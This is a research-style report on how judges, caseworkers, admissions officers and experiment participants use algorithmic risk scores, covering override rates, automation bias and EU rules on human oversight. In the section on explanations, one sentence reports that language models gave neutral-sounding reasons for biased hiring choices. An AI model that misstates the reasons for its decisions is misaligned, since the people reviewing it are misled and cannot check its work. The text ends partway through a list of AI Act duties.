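Much of the early enthusiasm for these tools came from the 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated an algorithm taking over bail decisions. In Albright's summary, the study found that the algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. Neither Dane County's trial nor the override rates in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that courts have come close to this result.

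The most obvious reason is that the simulation replaced the judge, whereas real courts give the score to a judge, who often disagrees with it. Judges disagree partly because they have aims that the score leaves out. In Virginia, where judges see a risk score when they sentence people, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as risky, and that judges used the tool less over time. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also think it is a reason for mercy. Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing judges may legitimately weigh several aims, while the bail judges in their study could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. An override that looks like a prediction error at a bail hearing may therefore be defensible at sentencing.

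A second reason is that ranking people by risk doesn't determine how many of them a court should jail. The 42% reduction happens only if someone decides to use the better predictions to release more people. Kentucky's legislature made that kind of choice when it set its threshold. Dane County's recommendations, by contrast, included cash bail more often than the judge was already requiring it.

The simplicity of the tools doesn't seem to be the main problem everywhere. Most courts use points formulas, while Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning. But Angelova and colleagues built a machine learning model of the same type and found that the city's points formula predicted misconduct about as well. In Dane County, weak prediction is a more plausible explanation. The printout there also gave an experienced judge little information that he didn't already look for, which limits what even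 an accurate score could add.

### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Judges who reject half of a tool's recommendations to detain people don't seem to be deferring to it. The override rates are evidence against the fear that judges will simply sign whatever the software suggests, as Cigna's doctors did. The rates are striking in the mid-Atlantic city, where haste alone did not make judges follow the tool. Hearings there usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never present, and judges generally made up their minds from the report beforehand.

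But an override rate doesn't measure automation bias, because a judge can override many recommendations and still follow too many of the wrong ones. In the same city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions in response to recommendations that added no new information about risk. The recommendations influenced these judges a good deal, and whether they did so too much depends on whether they were right for the people concerned.

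In Dane County, the judge was free to reject the PSA's recommendations, and Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for signs that he could tell good ones from bad. They examined cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail separately from those in which it recommended a signature bond, and found no clear improvement in his decisions in either group.

If the estimates are right, most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city relied too little on the algorithm's ranking. They would have made fewer mistakes by following it more closely, but the best tenth of judges would have made more. A court would therefore want to give some judges more freedom than others, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, and the judges' credentials hardly help.

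A court could instead show the judge risk scores only in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that Dane County should have given its judge the PSA printout only when both scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on. Following that rule would have reduced mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing the judge the PSA.

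## What caseworkers and admissions officers do with scores

Child-protection workers make a decision much like a bail judge's, but with less information. When someone phones a hotline to report that a child may be neglected, staff must decide within minutes, from the call and old records, whether to send an investigator. By 2021, 26 American states had considered using predictive software for such work, according to an ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

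### What the call screener sees in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the most prominent of these tools. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever the allegation amounts to abuse, so the score matters only for the other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

The first version, which most of the research covers, contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The models used county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier child-protection cases, criminal history, mental health care and welfare benefits, but not race. Each model scored each child from 1 to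 20, and staff saw only the highest number. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched child welfare staff at work for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate before running the scoring tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. If any child had a foster-care score of 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, and the supervisor had to document a reason for not ordering one. Supervisors still declined to investigate 21% of the children flagged this way.

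The county has since added a recommendation not to investigate some families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as a low-risk notice for families with low scores and no young children. Screeners can ignore the notice without anyone's approval, so the rules make it easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to leave one alone.

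### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year, a database fault made some of the scores wrong. It returned zeros where the county did have records, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

Among children whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When they investigated a child whose score was too low, the county offered services to the family in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for the other children with the same displayed scores. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of the children flagged as mandatory but 57%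 of those flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still see the correct records in the county's database and had learned the job before the tool existed. Both probably helped, but these results don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had often not seen, better than they matched the scores on the screen. But a screener who ignored the tool and read the file would produce much the same pattern.

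Staff took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for children whose correct score made an investigation mandatory rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. This is a before-and-after comparison, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the type of calls that would explain the rise.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. If newer staff do rely on the score more, the county could lose some of its protection against a faulty score as those senior colleagues retire.

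### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues compared the tool with the people using it. If the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

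| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, cut-off of 15 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held up, but the first row shows that the gap was nearly the same before the tool as after it. Staff therefore seem mostly to have avoided taking on the tool's disparity, rather than to have used the tool to reduce their own. The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children of both races than staff did, and the county has never proposed it.

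In the original data, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate. The measure of accuracy was also weak, because it counts a decision to investigate as correct if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the family again, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

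In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool missed. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the same researchers, quotes a worker who said that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old sentences on their records, disregarding those sentences would narrow the gap even if the worker never thought about race.

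Rittenhouse and colleagues give the tool itself more credit. They studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the racial gap in investigation rates fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9, after the tool arrived. It fell by 6 points among the families with the highest scores, for whom an investigation had become the default. The racial gap in how often children were taken from home within three months roughly halved, though that estimate is less certain. The researchers counted families instead of children and used a longer period before the tool, which may be why they found a larger change than the table shows. The overall gap in investigations later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

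### Objections to the tool and the county's answers

Some critics object that the tool predicts foster care and repeat reports. These depend on what officials and neighbours do, and both can happen to a family that has not harmed a child. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research arguing that agencies already watch some families too closely and that tools like Allegheny's build this into their scores. A family that has used public services also has more records for the model to count. Others, including the writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, fear that a county short of money will one day let the software decide.

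The county replies that the tool supports staff and never replaces them. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county commissioned an ethical review before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The evaluation's results were mixed. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. They also report that racial gaps narrowed in investigation rates but may have widened in accuracy. In November 2018, the county stopped using welfare benefits as an input.

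The studies of staff support the county's claim that people still make the decisions. They don't resolve the objection about what the tool predicts, because their measure of a good decision also depends largely on what the agency did next. A better test would use evidence of harm from outside the agency.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides such evidence from a trial of a similar tool, built by some of the same people. The trial took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five workers decide together which reports to investigate. For 17 months, chance determined whether a team could see a family's scores. The trial included 4,681 children, whom the researchers linked to statewide hospital records.

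The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. Hospital visits involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. Both results are close to the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046 for the index and 0.068 for injuries). The researchers had named the six components in advance, but not the formula for combining them. They detected no change in how often children were reported again or removed from home.

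When the teams could see the score, they investigated different children at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When they did investigate, they found an injury about 11% of the time, compared with 6% without the score.

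Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history. The score used only past records, not the new allegation. A child with a long history may score 19 when the latest call describes nothing that legally counts as neglect, while a child with no history may score 2 when the call describes sexual abuse. Words about custody, siblings and recent changes became somewhat more common in the teams' notes when the score was available, which suggests that the teams spent more of the discussion on what was new.

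If that is right, a score can improve decisions without making them match the score more closely. A researcher who measured only how often the teams agreed with the tool would have concluded that it had no effect.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. The estimates suggest that access to the score narrowed racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in harm by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which came from a problem with a software command. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

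The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, this policy would have done no better than teams that could see the score, and it would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

By contrast, high scores seem to have rarely changed workers' decisions in Douglas, another Colorado county. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed recordings of discussions of 207 reports, some with a score available. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the workers' decision. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they often said the tool gave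 too much weight to the past.

The two studies could both be right. If a score led workers to ask a different question about a family, that would not appear in a transcript as a change of mind. But the hospital results could also be partly due to chance, and a second trial of similar size would help settle this. A parallel trial in Douglas County was too small and too disrupted by the pandemic to measure what happened to the children.

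### Two scores for the same applicant

A researcher can test whether a score influences the people who use it by changing the score and nothing else. Deliberately giving some people a less accurate score would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues used two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed.

The researchers ran the experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle, after the university had stopped requiring standardised tests. Both models used past decisions to predict how likely the university was to admit each applicant, and gave a score from 1 to 10. One was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

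The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants (14,305 people), with an average gap of about two points on the ten-point scale. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. It did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores, and there was no sign of an effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

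Yet admission rates rose steadily with the score on the screen. The models had learned to predict officers' decisions from many of the same facts the officers read, so scores and decisions would tend to agree even if nobody looked at the scores. Similarly, the judge in Dane County usually agreed with recommendations he had not seen. An agreement rate therefore can't show that software influences decisions, or that people are exercising independent judgment. Both claims require a comparison with what the same people would have decided after seeing a different score or no score.

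The experiment could have missed an effect that matters to applicants. The university admitted only 5.44% of all applicants, so even a small change in percentage points is a large change in someone's chances. With a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, the experiment had a four in five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 points. An effect of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4.0% to 4.9%, an increase of almost a quarter. The data rule out effects much larger than one point.

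Lee and colleagues can't tell why the score made so little difference. Officers may have given it hardly any weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The university presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and never used it as a cut-off. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. The choice of model would matter far more in an office that rejected everyone who scored below 5. The experiment also didn't test whether having a score at all changed decisions, since every application had one.

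Universities also use algorithms to help students after they enrol. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of one such programme at Georgia State University. Kara Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers in the trial had plausibly chosen about two-thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm did not have. Crediting the algorithm with every intervention could therefore overstate its role about threefold. The advisers' styles also affected how students did, so the same algorithm may help one adviser's students more than another's.

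## Experiments on why reviewers accept or reject advice

Field studies can show that a score changed people's decisions, but they rarely show why. An experiment can keep the case the same and change one thing about the advice, such as its source or whether it comes with reasons. Most of these experiments use hypothetical decisions with little at stake, so they are better at identifying causes than at showing how much those causes matter in a court or a benefit office.

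### What a person adds to the software

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. In 2024 they pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of software. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

| Performance of people working with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
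|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 higher | 0.53 higher |
| Compared with whichever was better alone, people or AI | 0.23 lower | 0.35 lower |

If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. This second result is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for and read the papers for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

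Results varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two at making decisions but better at creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at spotting bad advice about it, while weaker performers overrule good advice.

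### Trust in algorithms

Research on trust began with two results that seem to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than human judgment. Giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves is called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found what they called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes this as people being more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a person.

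Later work suggests that both reactions are real and depend on the situation. Aversion is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to research cited in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). It is also often stronger among experts. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also increases aversion, so investigators could come to distrust even a good fraud model, because most of the people it flags may be innocent.

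People also misjudge when their own knowledge is worth more than the software's. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of default for each of two loan applicants, and a loan officer thinks the risk is 60% for both. The officer has just learned that the first applicant's employer is closing, but has only a hunch about the second. An officer who always settles halfway, at 40%, relies too much on the model in the first case and too little in the second. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found this pattern. The same habit can therefore look like automation bias or algorithm aversion, depending on the case.

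### The power to adjust the advice

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, reports an experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, predicted other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate.

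The students chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate as it was, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also lists control over the result among the remedies for algorithm aversion.

But when the students used this control, they made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice. The profiles that misled the advisers may have misled the students too. The students adjusted the algorithm's estimates less often than the nearly identical human ones, but the resulting loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

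An institution that lets staff override its software may therefore make them more willing to use it without making the decisions any better.

### Beliefs about the person being judged

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group, which is called selective adherence. A 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this with predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

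The researchers then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and did not find selective adherence. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, or the earlier result may not apply to professionals.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, looked for unequal use of a risk score. They recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to estimate the risk that 25 real defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a score from a model about as accurate as those that courts use. For each defendant, the researchers measured the score's influence as

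influence = (t − c)/(r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, t is the average estimate of those who did, and r is the score itself. If people estimate 30% without the score and 42% with it, and the score is 50%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

The score's average influence on participants' estimates was 0.61. When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants who saw the score also gave estimates higher than the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white ones.

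The effect on the estimates was small. When the score was higher than a participant's own estimate, it raised that estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Part of the disparity arose because participants counted criminal records twice. They raised their estimates above the score for defendants with long records, even though the score already included those records, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

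The score made people more accurate. Participants who saw it wrongly rated 14.8% of harmless defendants as likely to cause trouble, compared with 17.7% for those who didn't, but the score alone was wrong about only 10.1%. People who felt more confident in their estimates tended to be less accurate, and participants could not tell how well the score performed on the defendants they saw.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

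The European Commission tested whether professionals would correct a biased model. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had earlier done sums or taken part in a lending game, and participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

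About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality. The rest had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and biased models equally often. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still changed who got chosen. People deciding alone favoured women, while those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference and those advised by the biased model favoured men. The biased model also made people less likely to choose Italians.

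Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion and conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their data support only part of this. Professionals' stated preferences did affect their choices, but by the same amount whether they had advice from either model or no advice, so the AI advice neither reduced nor increased the effect of their biases.

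Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, so anyone who chose three of the four had to favour one group. The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

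| Simulated AI recommendations | Chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as it did. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

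This isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because the CVs were equally good. Participants had no evidence that a recommendation was wrong, and following it did not make their choices worse. But many real shortlists include close cases like these, and a biased tool could decide them all in the same direction without any reviewer making an obvious mistake.

Several differences might explain why the European professionals followed the advice less. Their applicants differed in visible ways, the professionals earned money for choosing well, and the researchers had told them what the biased model was doing. The two experiments also measured agreement differently, so the 55% and the 90% aren't directly comparable.

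### Wrong marks, too harsh or too lenient

The direction of an error can affect whether a reviewer corrects it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The teachers could then revise the mark.

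The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which about 1,300 teachers revised marks, some of them labelled as AI-generated. When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the label said AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A general trust in AI would presumably have affected both kinds of error, so these teachers seem to have been more willing to accept AI marks that were harsh.

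The wrong mark affected teachers' revisions more than the label saying whether AI or a person had given it. The technology site Silicon Canals reports that when teachers believed a person had given the harsh mark, their revised marks were still off by 1.384 points on average. The label "AI" would raise that error to about 1.7 points. The task was not too difficult, since teachers could have found the correct mark with one subtraction from a list of five ticks and crosses. But each teacher marked only one exercise, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and may have taken less care than with a real student.

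### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals for new products and services, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons.

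Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Evaluators who saw written reasons agreed with the AI more often because of them, but decided no better than those who saw only the recommendation. They were more inclined to agree when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. There were also signs that written reasons led them to reject unusual proposals with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the AI persuaded some evaluators to go against an expert panel's judgment.

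Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Lane and colleagues assigned explanations at random, so their study provides stronger evidence about cause, but it covers only one kind of task.

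The two findings are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on whether the reviewer can check it. A caseworker can check in a minute whether "the applicant's March payslip is missing", but a fluent paragraph about the applicant's poor prospects gives them nothing to verify. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, as in the hiring tests where models gave neutral reasons for biased choices.

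### Attempts to improve how people use advice

The most promising remedy is to change the advice rather than the reviewer. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out that a recommendation matters only when it changes the reviewer's mind. If managers ignore the software when they feel sure, the software should give the advice that is best for the cases they are unsure about.

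Suppose 100 job applicants have the same test result, and 60 of them would do well. An interviewer is confident about 40, of whom 36 would do well, and will hire them whatever the software recommends. The interviewer is unsure about the other 60, of whom only 24 would do well.

| The interviewer's decision on the 60 doubtful applicants | Good workers rejected | Poor workers hired |
|---|---|---|
| Hires them, as the software advises | 0 | 36 |
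| Rejects them, as the software advises | 24 | 0 |

Software that looks only at the test result will recommend hiring all 100, since most would do well. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, recommending rejection is better, because it affects only the doubtful cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested several ways of designing recommendations in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who received it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. This is unusual, since a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite found that people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16 of 53 articles. To use the method, though, an employer must know when its managers are unsure. In work by Noti and Chen that McLaughlin and Spiess discuss,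 software that withheld advice in some cases made people rely more on the advice they did get.

Feedback on how earlier decisions turned out also looks useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combining such feedback with explanations was most promising. A marker can learn the right answer within seconds, but a bail judge may wait months for feedback and gets none on defendants who stay in jail.

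Changing how the score is presented has worked less well. In a second 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared several formats, including one in which people made their own prediction before seeing the score. Some formats improved accuracy, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was performing better, and none eliminated bias in how they used it.

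Warnings and training have mixed results:

- Cues that warned people about unusual cases helped them adjust an AI's forecasts, according to research cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026).
- A short lesson on how AI works did not reduce over-reliance in a preprint by Puppart and Aru, which is listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module about the marking experiment.
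- Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. This appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but no direct comparison between the groups was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A benefit office could, for example, let software check the arithmetic while a caseworker judged whether a claimant had meant to mislead. This finding also comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the gains.

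### Why judges override advice that people in experiments follow

Experiments that find over-reliance and court studies that find frequent overrides can both be right, partly because they measure different things. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are correct, and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, the judge will reject 24 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones. The judge would look independent in a study that counted overrides, but a study that counted uncorrected errors would show that the judge had accepted 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

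Reviewers in real institutions also know more than the software does. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex, so they had little to add. A judge has much more information, but that doesn't guarantee better overrides, as the mid-Atlantic bail study showed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports a similar finding from a study of 15 service companies, in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires.

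Expertise makes people readier to reject advice, but it doesn't reliably help them reject bad advice. The teachers who left harsh marks too low, for example, were experts at marking. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited from online task sites gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on such recruits may understate how much AI can help professionals.

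Green and Chen's participants also had less at stake than judges do. They could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, and nobody was jailed because of their estimates. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* cites research that found people are more averse to algorithms in decisions with serious consequences. A judge might therefore resist advice that an online participant would accept.

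Accountability could lead a judge to accept or reject advice. Kentucky's recommendations to release may have protected judges from blame. But most overrides by the mid-Atlantic judges were of recommendations to detain, which exposed the judges to more blame, so fear of criticism can't explain most of these overrides. A better explanation is that the judges preferred to release more people or were confident in what they knew about the defendant.

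## Laws that require a human in the decision

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to protect people from bad automated decisions. Such a law has to define how much a person must do for a decision not to count as automated. The European Union, Britain, California and Colorado define this differently. Checking whether an institution meets any of these definitions is easier than checking whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

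### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan or benefit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

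European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each decision. Amsterdam's appeal court took a similar view in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what those employees were qualified to judge, and the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

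The rule is harder to apply when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its method in outline but kept secret the weight it gave each factor, and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

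The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision. The lender would then have to explain a score without knowing how it worked, while the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it. Judge Lin reasoned similarly when she held that Workday could be liable for rejecting applicants on behalf of employers. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet, on what a company must explain to the person it has scored.

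It can be hard to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score. A high refusal rate among people with low scores is not enough, because loan officers may reach the same conclusion as the agency from the same payment records. The Dane County judge, similarly, often agreed with recommendations he had not seen. The evidence is stronger when a bank answers within seconds and no employee has opened the file.

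### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have set out when organisations may automate a decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Under a strict reading of the current law, an online lender cannot claim that automating its refusals is necessary if it could hire loan officers to make them. Under the Commission's text, being able to hire loan officers would not have ruled out that claim.

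National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, objected to part of this. The Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes a version that keeps the prohibition and moves the point about contracts to a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation. A May draft by the Council (2026) adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

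EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, had already welcomed the Council's decision not to change the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Barczentewicz regrets that the binding text no longer includes the point about contracts, and expects data protection regulators to read the exceptions narrowly (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Both the Commission's text and the Council's May draft keep the words "based solely on automated processing", so neither would settle how much a human reviewer has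 to do.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
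- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system
- remain aware of automation bias, which the act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output.

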